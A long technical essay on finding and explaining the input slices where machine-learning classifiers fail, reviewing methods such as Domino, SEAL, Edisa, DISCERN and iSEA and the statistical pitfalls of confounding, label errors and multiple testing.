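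To name a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its examples and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. The difference represents what sets the group apart from that class. Domino compares this difference with the embeddings of a list of thousands of phrases and picks the closest match, so the name can only be a phrase already on the list. For photographs, the embeddings come from CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in the same space.

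### How often Domino finds a known slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The slices were rare in the training data, were often mislabelled there, or lacked a feature that usually accompanied the class. Domino identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's correct name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on the slice type, and in the top ten for 49% to 57%.

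The score for a group was the share of its ten most typical examples that belonged to the known slice, so a group could get a perfect score by capturing only ten images from a slice of a thousand. On photographs where the classifier had relied on a misleading feature, simply sorting the images by correct label and predicted label worked better than the mixture model.

The choice of embedding also mattered. For classifiers trained on photographs, general-purpose embeddings gave scores nearly 15 points higher than the classifiers' own internal activations. The gap was much smaller when a classifier relied on a misleading feature, presumably because its activations then have to represent that feature.

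### SEAL and the error rate of a name

*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for text that does use the classifier's own activations. It keeps roughly the 2% of texts with the highest loss, divides them into about √(*n*/2) clusters for *n* texts, and uses GPT-3 to give each cluster a short name. Names for clusters of more than 25 texts tended to be generic, such as "restaurant reviews", so SEAL splits large clusters further.

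Rajani and colleagues then took the more specific names and measured accuracy on all the texts that matched them. These are some of the results for three classifiers that sort reviews into positive and negative:

| Data | Name | Matching reviews | Error rate | Error rate on all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Club reviews | 574 | 10% | 5% |
| Yelp | Waterfront business reviews | 11 | 28% | 5% |
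| Amazon | Bath product reviews | 78 | 21% | 11% |
| Amazon | Eragon book reviews | 28 | 33% | 11% |
| IMDB | Reviews of foreign films | 262 | 20% | 14% |

A cluster's error rate can be very different from the error rate on all the inputs that match its name. With two classes, a wrong prediction always has a higher loss than a right one, so if 5% of the Yelp predictions are wrong, the 2% with the highest loss are all errors. The cluster that GPT-3 named "club reviews" had an error rate of 100%, but the classifier labelled 90% of all club reviews correctly.

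Even the lower figures may be too high, because the reviews that match the name include the errors used to generate it. An error rate of 28% on 11 waterfront reviews means three errors, and all three may have been among the examples given to GPT-3. Finding out whether the classifier has trouble with waterfront reviews requires testing it on new ones.

SEAL also shares a weakness with reading errors by hand. It forms clusters from high-loss texts only, so it can't notice that the classifier handles most similar texts well. (Some clusters had names such as "terrible food" although their reviews carried positive labels. There the classifier was often right and the label wrong.)

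### Edisa and the DEIM benchmark

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) adapts Domino's mixture model to text. Domino records only the correct label and the one the classifier chose. The adapted version, Edisa, uses the classifier's probabilities, so it can distinguish a narrow miss from a confident mistake.

Suppose a classifier gives a neutral tweet probabilities of 0.7 for negative, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for positive. Edisa subtracts these probabilities from the correct answer, which is 0 for negative, 1 for neutral and 0 for positive. The result, (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1), is the "error-distance". Edisa then groups examples by fitting normal distributions to the embedding, the error-distance and the probabilities, each with its own weight. A group counts as an error slice if the classifier's accuracy in it is below a chosen threshold.

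Edisa can also assign new texts to these groups without their correct labels, by adding up the probabilities for every label a text might have. DEIM, the benchmark that Hua and colleagues published with Edisa, tests this in its first task. The method learns groups from labelled texts and then flags new texts that fall into error slices. The score is the share of flagged texts that the classifier mislabelled.

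They ran this on nine datasets, which included grammar judgements, pairs of questions and toxic comments, with three classifiers built on language models that are now obsolete. The averages were:

| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Least confident predictions | Random texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.3% | 18.1% |

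Flagging the texts on which the classifier was least confident worked better than Domino and came within four points of Edisa on ELECTRA. The comparison is slightly unfair to Domino, because Domino flagged more texts than Edisa in 18 of the 27 combinations of dataset and classifier, while the confidence method flagged the same number as Edisa. Someone who only wants to know which predictions to distrust may still not need clusters.

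Edisa was also sensitive to its settings. On the grammar data with BERT, when the embedding had a weight of 0.15, it flagged 38 sentences, 63% of them errors. At 0.2, it flagged 58 sentences, 50% of them errors. At 1, it flagged only one sentence, which BERT had classified correctly.

DEIM's second task concerns explanations. Hua and colleagues compiled 38 features, from sentence length and negation to the religion of people mentioned. In one test, they took a group of misclassified texts that shared a feature, mixed in other texts, and checked how many of the group each method put into error slices. Edisa and Domino performed similarly, with average F1 scores of 29.2% and 28.1%, but Domino did better on comments about gender and race.

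Edisa's average precision in this test was 19%. This is hard to interpret because texts picked at random would reach about 50% if half of each mixture shared the feature, as the paper's description implies.

In another test, they looked for features that were significantly more common inside an error slice than outside it. Edisa scored 21.7 and Domino 20.3 on a measure that combines how many features they found with how well the slices matched them. The test used a threshold of 0.05 for each feature and slice, and Hua and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests. (A third part of DEIM uses the slices to improve the classifier.)

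### Asking people which examples belong

Clustering groups examples without a person specifying which similarities matter. In their 2025 work on active slice discovery, Zhang and colleagues let a person guide the grouping. The person judges whether a comment belongs to a slice, and the program trains a small classifier on these answers and selects the next comment to judge.

For the slice "disagree", which contains comments that provoked disagreement, asking about the comments on which the small classifier was least certain worked better than asking about varied or random ones. A neural network that took Llama 3.1's internal representations as input reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 answers, though it needed careful tuning.

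A simpler linear classifier reached 81% with 3,500 answers. It reached 83% with 1,000 answers when it used features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses the internal representations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any one text.

Annotators had already defined the slices, so these accuracies don't show that the program can discover an unknown one, or that the toxicity classifier does badly on these slices. Accuracy can also overstate how well a detector works. If 80% of the comments lie outside a slice, a detector that always answers "no" is 80% accurate.

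### Grouping the runs of an AI agent

Examples can also be grouped by something other than the input text. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) grouped 500 attempts that a software agent made to fix reported bugs. It described each attempt by ten numbers, most from the agent's log, such as the share of its steps spent on testing.

Their program starts with random divisions of the attempts into groups, then repeatedly recombines and alters the better divisions. It looks for groups whose members succeed or fail together, behave similarly, and differ from other groups. Each group has at least five members, and the maximum is 16 to 19, depending on the data.

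On average, 97% to 98% of the attempts in a group had the same outcome, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. The higher figure is unsurprising, because the search used the outcomes and was built to maximise it. In one dataset, where the agent fixed 282 of the 500 bugs, sorting the attempts by outcome and cutting the list into groups of ten would produce at most one mixed group, without using any information about the agent's behaviour.

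A better test is how similarly the agent behaved within each group. CASPER's groups had a higher average similarity than those of both clustering methods on two of three datasets, with 0.68 against 0.64 and 0.54 on the first. On the third, one clustering method scored higher than CASPER, with 0.60 against 0.56.

CASPER looks for what got worse after a change to the model or the prompt. It represents each group by a few of its attempts instead of describing the group in words. Muse and colleagues reran one to four bugs per group on the changed system and ranked the groups by how likely they were to have got worse. This improved their ranking score by 8% to 49% over a random order. But with four bugs per group, CASPER has to rerun 208 to 240 of the 500 bugs, while a random order needs none.

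### Why a description needs its own test

A rule picks out exactly the examples it describes. The slice for "bank" and "river" contains every tweet with both words, and its 60% error rate is measured on all 40 of them. A cluster's description, however, is a guess about what its members have in common. It may also fit examples outside the cluster, which the classifier may label correctly.

In the invented test set of 2,400 tweets, suppose a method returns a cluster of 50 misclassified tweets, 30 of which are questions:

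| | Tweets | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the cluster | 30 | 30 |
| Other tweets in the cluster | 20 | 20 |
| Questions elsewhere | 470 | 70 |
| Other tweets elsewhere | 1,880 | 360 |

Questions make up 60% of the cluster and 20% of the other tweets, so a test like the one in DEIM would report "question" as a significant feature. But the classifier mislabels 100 of the 500 questions, or 20%, which is the same as the baseline. The share of questions in this cluster of errors therefore doesn't show how often the classifier fails on questions.

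*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) checks descriptions more thoroughly. It clusters texts by their embeddings alone and keeps the clusters where the classifier's error rate is above the baseline. GPT-3.5 Turbo describes what the texts in a cluster share. A second language model, Mixtral, then judges which texts inside and outside the cluster fit the description, and GPT-3.5 Turbo uses these judgements to revise the description. The process stops when the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside the cluster and less than 20% of those outside, or after five revisions.

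The revisions can be subtle. For one cluster of news articles, the first description mentioned legal and regulatory challenges in the internet and technology sectors, and the revised one added that the articles debated these issues.

The stopping rule tests whether the description fits the cluster, but it allows the description to match up to 20% of the text outside, which can be a lot. For a cluster of 40 tweets with an error rate of 60%, a description at the limits would match 32 of them and 472 of the other 2,360. If the matching tweets inside and outside the cluster have the same error rates as the rest of their group, the 504 matches contain about 110 errors, or 22%. The description would pass, but a developer who collected tweets that fit it would find an error rate barely above the baseline.

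Menon and Srivastava also asked 24 people to judge whether new texts belonged to an error-prone cluster. Those who had read a description of the cluster were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who had seen examples from it. The descriptions therefore helped people recognise members of a cluster, but this test did not measure whether the classifier does badly on everything that fits a description.

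Testing a group's description requires finding all the texts that match it and computing their error rate, a step that SEAL includes. A language model can do the matching, as in SemSlicer. The description then works like any other condition, with the same risk that texts are tagged wrongly.

### What people conclude from a group

In 2023, Johnson and colleagues tested the whole process, from grouping examples to drawing conclusions from the groups. They used images, so the details of their results may not apply to text. A neural network detected objects in everyday photographs, and they chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four groups from each of three sources, 60 groups in total.

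The first source was Domino. The second was PlaneSpot, a related method that clusters the network's activations together with its confidence and ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. The third was a set of randomly chosen errors, as a stand-in for a developer who just looks through mistakes.

Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and wrote down where they thought the network did badly. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for every group. To check each hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank other photographs by how well they matched it, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that did match. They found at least 15 such photographs for 136 hypotheses and left out the other 44. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical photographs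 of the same object.

| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Images in the group that fitted the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

The only statistically significant difference in the share of correct hypotheses was between Domino and random errors. Both methods differed significantly from random errors in the number of fitting images. People who looked at a Domino group were about twice as likely to form a correct hypothesis as people who looked at random errors, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses from Domino groups were wrong.

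The participants had no good way to tell which hypotheses were correct. The number of images that fitted a hypothesis was almost unrelated to whether it was correct, with a correlation of 0.06. For groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images.

Johnson and colleagues blame the methods' preference for groups with high error rates. Suppose 200 photographs show giraffes with zebras, and the network misses the giraffe in 20 of them. A method that looks for errors may return exactly those 20. They all fit the description "giraffes with zebras", but the network handles 90% of the photographs that fit it correctly. Several participants in the study asked to see more than the 20 images in a group, and one wanted to check the hypothesis against other images from the dataset.

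People also described the same group differently. All three readers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one of these, all three wrote that the network had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

The result for any single hypothesis is imprecise, because with 15 photographs an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. CLIP also tends to pick clear views of an object. The network found the broccoli in 88% of CLIP's top 100 broccoli photographs, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs, so the researchers compared each hypothesis with another sample that CLIP had picked. Their main findings still held when they chose and compared the photographs in other ways.

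### What rules avoid and what they share

Rules avoid the disagreement about which examples belong in a slice. Three people who read "bank and river" will collect the same 40 tweets, and nobody has to search for matching examples before checking the error rate. The slice also includes every matching example that the classifier got right, so those can't be overlooked. These advantages depend on the rule's conditions being exact, and they weaken when a language model decides whether a text meets a condition.

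People can still draw different conclusions from the same rule. One reader may take "bank and river" to mean that the classifier struggles with tweets about nature, while another may suspect that it confuses two meanings of "bank". Both explanations go beyond the rule, so each needs testing on tweets that fit the explanation, just as a cluster's description does. Johnson and colleagues' study didn't include rules, so it doesn't measure how often people misread them.

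Both approaches also need fresh data to check their results, because both report the groups with the most errors. The need is greater when the errors helped to form the clusters. Domino groups tweets partly by label and prediction, so it could return groups full of errors even if the 480 errors were scattered over the tweets at random, and a significance test on those same tweets would be worthless. To check such a cluster, a developer can assign new tweets to it using only their embeddings and then compute the error rate.

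Forming clusters without using the errors, as DISCERN does, has the advantage of leaving fewer candidates to test. A search over pairs of 500 words has 124,750 candidates, while clustering might produce 100 groups. With a Bonferroni correction, a group of 120 tweets would need 40 errors to pass the test if it were one of 100 clusters, and 48 if it were one of the 124,750 pairs. DISCERN doesn't use this advantage, because it keeps every cluster with an error rate above the baseline, and about half of all clusters would be above it by chance.

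Clustering, like decision trees, has trouble with overlapping slices. Edisa and CASPER put each example in exactly one group, so a tweet that mentions both a refund and a delay can count towards only one of the two problems. Each problem may therefore look smaller than it is.

Clusters can help a developer notice errors that no column records, such as GPT-5's mistakes about which of two cities is further north. The developer can then turn an idea from a cluster into a condition and test it on new examples, as with any rule.

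## When a real slice points to the wrong cause

A slice can pass a strict significance test, hold up on new data and still mislead a developer about why the classifier fails. The test compares error rates inside and outside the slice, so it can only show that a word and the errors tend to occur together. Repantis and colleagues say of JANUS that a confirmed condition is an association and may not be the cause.

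### When the slice holds more of a difficult class

Suppose 800 of the 2,400 invented tweets are neutral, and the classifier mislabels 40% of those but only 10% of the 1,600 positive and negative ones. That gives 320 + 160 = 480 errors, the same 20% error rate as before. Suppose also that 80 of the 120 tweets with "bank" are neutral, perhaps because many are news headlines.

| | With "bank" | Without "bank" |
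|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 32 of 80 (40%) | 288 of 720 (40%) |
| Positive or negative | 4 of 40 (10%) | 156 of 1,560 (10%) |
| All tweets | 36 of 120 (30%) | 444 of 2,280 (19.5%) |

Within each class, the word makes no difference. The 10.5-point gap in the bottom row arises only because two thirds of the tweets with "bank" are neutral, compared with about a third of the others. Statisticians call this confounding. More data would make the wrong explanation look better supported, because ten times as many tweets in the same proportions would give it a tiny p-value.

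With many classes, a single adjusted figure is easier to read than a table. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, reweight the whole test set until it has the same mix as the slice, and then compare the two. For "bank", the reweighted error rate is

2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 10% = 30%,

which is exactly the slice's own rate.

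An adjusted difference of zero can hide a group of inputs on which the classifier does unusually badly. In the earlier example, the classifier mislabelled 24 of the 40 tweets with both "bank" and "river". Class mix can't explain this, because we would expect only 16 errors even if all 40 tweets were neutral. If they are all neutral, the other 40 neutral tweets with "bank" contain only eight errors, and the two error rates, 60% and 20%, average to the 40% expected for neutral tweets. A developer who dropped "bank" after adjusting for class would never find the high error rate on tweets that also contain "river".

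Although class mix explains the higher error rate in the "bank" slice, the classifier still mislabels 40% of neutral tweets, and that may be the fault to fix. Pfohl and colleagues warn that adjusted comparisons may not separate the errors of a poorly fitted model from those that even the best possible model would make. The adjusted difference for "bank" is zero whether neutral tweets are ambiguous or the classifier was badly trained.

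The opposite mistake is to treat every difference that remains within a class as a defect. Pfohl and colleagues show that even an ideal model will generally have such differences if it can identify an example's group, and a text classifier can detect the word "bank". If most tweets with "bank" are neutral, a good classifier will be more likely to predict "neutral" when the word appears, so it will make fewer errors on the neutral tweets with "bank" and more on the non-neutral ones.

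Variables other than class can also be confounders. In the paper's experiments on US census survey data, adjusting for people's other recorded characteristics reduced the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups more when the task was to predict income than when it was to predict public health insurance. The paper recommends choosing what to adjust for based on knowledge of how the data came about. For tweets, the variables might be length, topic or source.

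### When the labels or the scoring are at fault

If a recorded label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error. Twelve wrong labels among the tweets with "bank" would produce all twelve extra errors if the classifier got those tweets right. A holdout set won't expose this if the same annotators labelled it under the same instructions.

Two of the three engineers who tried iSEA suspected label errors in some of its slices, according to Yuan and colleagues. Hedderich and colleagues found a clearer case when they used Premise on a model that marks names in text. They traced one group of patterns, words such as "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel", to Bible excerpts in the test data, OntoNotes. Nobody had marked the names in those excerpts, so the model got an error for correctly marking "Samuel" as a person. The milder problem behind the patterns "Wall Street" and "'s" was that OntoNotes and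 the model's training data follow different conventions for such names.

Bad reference answers can also make a model look better than it is. In the Visual7W data, the recorded answer to questions with "clock" and "time" was usually the placeholder for words outside the vocabulary, so the model got credit for these questions without having to read a clock.

Sometimes the answer key is fine and the scoring is too strict. In the picture questions that Gao and colleagues used, ten people had answered each question, and a model's score was

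min(*n* / 3, 1),

where *n* is the number of people who gave exactly the same answer as the model. Asked where the apple was, ViLBERT answered "table", but the expected answer was "on desk". Asked where the boys in soccer uniforms were, it answered "field" instead of "soccer field". The rule for questions that begin "where is the" and mention a fruit had an error rate of 80%, and a developer might conclude from it that ViLBERT can't locate fruit. Gao and colleagues blame the scoring. They think that accepting synonyms might rescue these two answers, but it wouldn't help with a lemon that ViLBERT placed "on plate" and the annotators "on right".

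Wu and colleagues tried to measure the problem for a 2018 model on similar data. They found that 29.9% of its errors were on questions to which people had given more than five different answers, and they suggest that about 30% of its mistakes probably shouldn't count as mistakes. That estimate is better read as an upper limit, since a model can also give a plainly wrong answer to a question on which people disagree.

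A developer can check for faulty labels by having someone relabel a sample from the slice without seeing the old labels or the predictions. The sample should include tweets that the classifier apparently got right, because rechecking only the apparent errors can lower the measured error rate but not raise it.

### When a word stands in for something else

Yuan and colleagues illustrate iSEA with a story about Alice, an invented developer of the DistilBERT model that compares pairs of sentences. Its accuracy drops from 80% on government documents, on which she trained it, to 72% on travel writing. The word at the top of iSEA's list is "island". Only 15 training examples contain it, so she suspects that the model is unfamiliar with the subject. Then she reads the sentences and finds three kinds of error:

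- The model may not connect a "botanical estate" with "many flowers".
- It may not know that Milos, a Greek island, is not in Africa.
- It may not connect a "financial center" with "banks" and "financial institutions".

The word "island" plays no obvious part in any of them. It probably marks passages that describe places, and such passages require many kinds of knowledge. If Alice had stopped at the rule, she might have collected more text about islands. Instead, she decides to train the model on geography, which addresses one of the three problems, and to look further into financial terms.

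All three diagnoses are guesses from reading. *CB-SLICE* (2026) tries to build part of the diagnosis into the search. It uses a model that first predicts named concepts and then derives the label from them, so it can separate slices where the model gets a concept wrong from slices where it gets every concept right but the combination is rare. The method requires training such a model, and it may work less well if the list of concepts is incomplete or the concepts are noisy.

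In the second story, Bob, a product manager, examines the 2020 sentiment model that misread neutral news about ISIS. Few of its training tweets, which date from 2013 to 2016, contain "isis", yet the model strongly associates the word with negative sentiment. For "kim jong un", the name missing from its training data, it tends to predict "neutral". Both rules consist of a name and a high error rate, but the model has learned too strong an association for "isis" and apparently none for "kim jong un". More training tweets about Kim Jong Un might fix the errors on his name, but fixing the errors on "isis" would require *neutral* tweets about ISIS.

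Bob also compares tweets with female, male and other pronouns. The error rate is higher for tweets with female pronouns, but because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, Yuan and colleagues conclude that the difference isn't significant. However, intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. Suppose two separate groups have error rates of 20% and 29%, each with a standard error of three points. The intervals overlap, running from about 14% to 26% and from 23% to 35%. But the difference of nine points has a standard error of only 4.2, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03.

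Some rules give even less of a clue to the cause than "island" does. A slice for "not", "best" and "work" can mix complaints with praise, and its errors could come from either. A rule on a preposition may not suggest any cause. Yuan and colleagues say that the rules do not reveal the underlying reason for the errors, which a person has to find.

### Which words moved the prediction

To help with this, iSEA uses SHAP, a method from 2017 that gives each word in a text a value for how much it raised or lowered the probability of a class. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, which DivExplorer uses to divide a slice's excess errors among its conditions, and applies it to divide the classifier's output for one text among the words.

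For a whole slice, iSEA counts the texts in which a word has a positive value and those in which it has a negative one. For speed, it considers only the three most influential words in each text for each class. The chart for "isis" showed that the word raised the probability of "negative" and lowered that of "positive". This is better evidence than the rule, which shows only that the word is present. If "bank" had hardly any influence on the predictions, a developer would have good reason to suspect class mix or bad labels.

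But the chart covers all predictions, not just errors. Suppose a name occurs in 100 tweets and pushes 90 of them towards "negative". The push usually helps if 70 of those 90 really are negative and usually hurts if only 20 are, but the bar in the chart is the same height in both cases. Separate counts for correct and incorrect predictions would show the difference.

The counts also leave out how strongly each word influenced the prediction. A word with a slight influence counts the same as a decisive one, and a word that always ranks fourth doesn't appear. Yuan and colleagues chose SHAP over two similar methods partly because it is faster and partly because it agrees better with human intuition. That agreement makes the charts easier to accept, but it doesn't protect against intuitions that are wrong.

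### How often the word occurs in training

iSEA also shows how often the words of a rule occur in the training data, under each label. Alice uses this to test her idea about financial terms. "Financial" appears more than 1,000 times in her training data, so she rules out unfamiliarity. What she has really ruled out is that the *word* is unfamiliar. The training examples may never have required the model to infer that a financial center has banks.

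A low count is also weak evidence, because much of any vocabulary is rare. The 15 examples with "island" would be stronger evidence if other words with about 15 training examples also had high error rates. If those words have baseline error rates, rarity isn't the explanation.

Counts are even harder to interpret for models that start from a general language model. Such models have already been trained on a lot of unlabelled text, where "isis" presumably appeared in grim contexts, so the link to negative sentiment may not come from the few labelled tweets at all.

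### How good the evidence for iSEA is

The tool's developers use the stories of Alice and Bob, who are hypothetical, to show what someone could do with it. The rest of the evidence is three 45-minute interviews with research engineers from a commercial software company. Each engineer got a tutorial and then analysed the 2020 sentiment model while thinking aloud.

All three users finished the task. Two named the list of rules among the most useful features, and the list gave two users ideas for their own word lists. The users spent most of their time reading the tweets and trying to understand the SHAP values, and one said they would mostly want to explore single examples. Two warned that other users might not understand terms such as "SHAP value".

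So engineers can use iSEA, and it helps them find places worth looking at. It is unknown whether they identify the right causes, because nobody checked their explanations or compared iSEA with another tool or with plain reading. The risk of wrong explanations is real, given how often people misjudged the clusters in Johnson and colleagues' experiment. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overgeneralising from three interviews, and they planned a formal user study.

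### Testing an explanation on correct predictions

An explanation that fits the errors may fit the correct predictions equally well. Rondeau and Hazen (2018) built their method around this problem in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*. They tested six versions of three models that answer questions by picking a phrase from a passage. Of 10,570 questions, 5,874 were "easy", meaning that all six versions gave exactly the right phrase.

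They read failures, guessed at a cause, turned the guess into something a program could measure, and tested whether that measurement separated the easy questions from the rest. They scored the separation by ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They usually kept an explanation if it reached 0.6 or improved on the explanations they already had.

| Measurement | AUC |
|---|---|
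| School grade level needed to read the text | 0.53 |
| Number of the question's words near the answer | 0.60 |
| Number of competing phrases of the right type | 0.65 |
| All accepted measurements and some rejected ones | 0.71 |

The models had no particular trouble with difficult passages, though anyone reading only the failures might well blame them. One easy question came with a dense paragraph on commutative rings. Rondeau and Hazen report that many errors could be explained by things people find hard, but that these were usually just as common among the successes. Even the accepted explanations are modest, and the figures may be slightly too high because the same questions were used for both fitting and testing.

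Looking at correct predictions also requires the right baseline. BiDAF correctly answers 79% of questions with a possible distractor. All of these questions have a name, date or similar item as the answer, and BiDAF gets 80% of such questions right, so its overall accuracy of 68% is the wrong baseline, for the same reason as in the "bank" example. Wu and colleagues used that baseline, which made BiDAF appear to have no weakness for distractors.

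Even 80% is not quite the right comparison, because it includes the questions with distractors. If nine in ten of these passages held a distractor, accuracy on the remaining tenth would have to be about 89%, ten points higher than on the passages with one. Rondeau and Hazen found, on the same dataset, that the share of easy questions fell as the number of competing names rose. Distractors may matter more than the participants in Wu and colleagues' study came to believe.

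Reading the errors is still the best source of ideas about the cause. In several of the long-chain failures that Repantis and colleagues examined, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned a code from the middle of the chain, such as the vendor code when the question asked for the renewal code. This suggests that the model stopped too early, which the error rate alone would not have shown. They add that the answer doesn't show how the model reasoned.

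### Rewriting the input

The most direct test is to remove the suspected cause and run the model again. Wu and colleagues did this for the 192 errors in which BiDAF had picked a wrong phrase of the right type. Errudite replaced the wrong phrase with the symbol "#" in every passage:

| BiDAF's new answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 91 |
| A different wrong phrase | 56 |
| The same place in the passage, now with "#" | 45 |

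The different wrong phrases were almost always other distractors. In the last group, the model selected a meaningless symbol, so something else must have led it to that position. Wu and colleagues conclude that distractors do mislead BiDAF when it fails, even though it usually answers correctly despite them.

The 91 corrected answers are weak evidence of why the model chose the wrong name. If a passage mentions only two people and the edit deletes the wrong name, a model that answers with a person's name can only choose the right one, whatever made it prefer the other. Rondeau and Hazen's results suggest one possible reason for that preference, that the wrong name stood closer to the words of the question. Changing those words while leaving the name in place would test this.

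Rewriting inputs can also show that a suspected cause explains only some of the errors. BiDAF treated "1641-1679" as a single word, so it could not return "1679" by itself. Wu and colleagues found 26 errors that seemed to fit this pattern, and a rule that put spaces around the dash changed the text in 13 of them. BiDAF then got four right, gave the same answer as before in five, and gave a different wrong answer in the other four.

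Some participants in the Errudite study rightly worried about side effects of the edits. Almost any edit will change a few predictions. In a task with two classes, changing a wrong prediction always corrects it, so testing an edit only on errors can't reveal any harm. The edit has to be tested on the correct predictions too. If replacing "bank" fixes nine of the 36 errors but makes nine of the 84 correct predictions wrong, the slice has as many errors as before. Replacing a harmless word in the same tweets gives an idea of how many predictions change from editing alone.

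Language models can make edits that a search-and-replace rule can't, such as removing the sarcasm from a tweet, but they tend to clean up other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was supposed to change. They studied the effect of such edits on reward models, which score language models' answers. When a language model reversed the sentiment of some answers and then reversed it back, the scores didn't return to their original values.

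Their solution is to rewrite each text twice, first removing the feature and then restoring it, and to compare the two rewrites. Suppose a classifier gives the wrong label an average probability of 60% on sarcastic tweets, 35% after a language model has made them plain, and 45% after it has made them sarcastic again. The model has tidied both rewrites, so the 10-point difference between them is the estimated effect of sarcasm. The 25-point drop from the original to the plain version also includes 15 points from the tidying.

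Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect. The second assumption is doubtful for a classifier's errors, because correcting a typo changes the label only if the classifier was close to choosing another one. Comparing the classifier's scores instead of its labels should reduce the problem. The rewrite must also leave the correct label unchanged, and a person may have to check that for each tweet.

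## Whether the rules help to repair the classifier

Repairing the classifier is another way to test a rule. If the classifier really is weak on tweets that contain both "bank" and "river", then adding 200 such tweets to its training data should help more than adding 200 random ones. The random tweets should come from the same source, because a classifier trained on little text of some kind will improve with almost any text of that kind.

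Even a successful repair may barely change the overall accuracy. The riverbank slice has 24 errors in 40 tweets. Lowering its error rate to the baseline of 20% would remove 16 errors but raise accuracy on all 2,400 tweets by only 0.67 percentage points. It is therefore better to measure the error rate inside the slice, and also outside it, where the repair may cause new errors. Both measurements need tweets that were not used to find the rule.

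### Training on sentences that match a pattern

Hedderich and colleagues tested Premise's patterns this way on a 2016 model that marks names in text. The model had an F1 score of 0.93 on CoNLL03, the news text it was trained for, but only 0.61 on the development set of OntoNotes, which covers more kinds of text. They took the 50 patterns that saved the most bits and drew five sentences for each from the OntoNotes training set. Two patterns matched nothing there, which left 240 sentences. They trained the model further on these sentences and repeated the draw and the training 20 times.

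| Further training | Mean F1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | |
| Random OntoNotes sentences | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| Sentences that match a pattern | 0.67 | 0.003 |

The gap between the last two rows is about eight standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The change of domain can't explain it either, because both sets of sentences come from OntoNotes. This is good evidence that the patterns pick out useful training sentences.

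It is less clear why those sentences are useful. Every sentence with "Wall Street" contains a name, but many random sentences contain none, so training on them does little to help the model mark names. Sentences that match a pattern of several words also tend to be longer. The paper does not compare the chosen sentences with random ones that have as many names and words, which would be a stricter control.

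Some of the gain could come from learning OntoNotes's labeling mistakes, such as the unmarked names in its Bible excerpts. If patterns such as "Jesus" and "Samuel" were among the 50, the further training taught the model to leave biblical names unmarked, which raises its score on OntoNotes but makes it worse at recognizing names. A model that learns OntoNotes's label conventions may also do worse on CoNLL03, but Hedderich and colleagues report no CoNLL03 score after the repair.

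Premise found the patterns on the development set, and the repair was apparently measured there too. The model never trained on those sentences, but Premise selected the patterns to fit the model's errors on them, so the gain on new OntoNotes text may be smaller.

### Sending questions to another model

A developer can also keep the model unchanged and send the inputs in its weak slices to another model. Many of ViLBERT's errors were on questions that required reading text in a picture. For example, it got 82.7% of "what" questions about letters wrong. Gao and colleagues took the 40 rules that best identified such questions and sent every matching question to M4C, a 2020 model that can read text in pictures.

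| | Development set | Test-standard set |
|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT alone | 68.75 | 69.64 |
| M4C alone | 53.17 | 55.28 |
| Both, divided by the rules | 69.44 | 69.82 |

The rules matched 3.86% of the test questions, so an overall gain of 0.18 points means a gain of about 4.7 points on those questions. Gao and colleagues did not try sending random questions to M4C, but M4C scores 14.36 points lower than ViLBERT, so sending it a random 3.86% of the questions would lower the overall score by about 0.55 points. Choosing the questions by the rules is clearly better than choosing them at random.

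The gain on the development set was 0.69 points, almost four times as large. Gao and colleagues had learned and selected the rules on that set, so one would expect a larger gain there.

The experiment didn't compare the mined rules with a rule written by hand. Someone who knew that ViLBERT can't read text in images could have sent M4C every question that begins "what number is". Many of the 40 rules already send it some of these questions. Scores also rose most on questions with numerical answers, from 50.7 to 51.79. The search may have been useful mainly for finding the problem. The repair can't harm performance on the other 96% of the questions, because ViLBERT still answers them as before.

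### Training on Wikipedia sentences about weak topics

Gao and colleagues chose 11 readable rules for RoBERTa by hand, on topics such as American states, kitchens and natural phenomena. They collected Wikipedia sentences that contained these words or narrower terms, along with the neighbouring sentences. They trained RoBERTa first on this text and then on CommonsenseQA.

The retrained model scored 78.7% on the development set. The paper doesn't report the original model's score there, but the rules' coverage figures suggest that it made 283 errors on the 1,221 questions, which would put its accuracy at about 76.8%. Retraining would then have improved accuracy by about two points, measured on the same questions that were used to find the rules.

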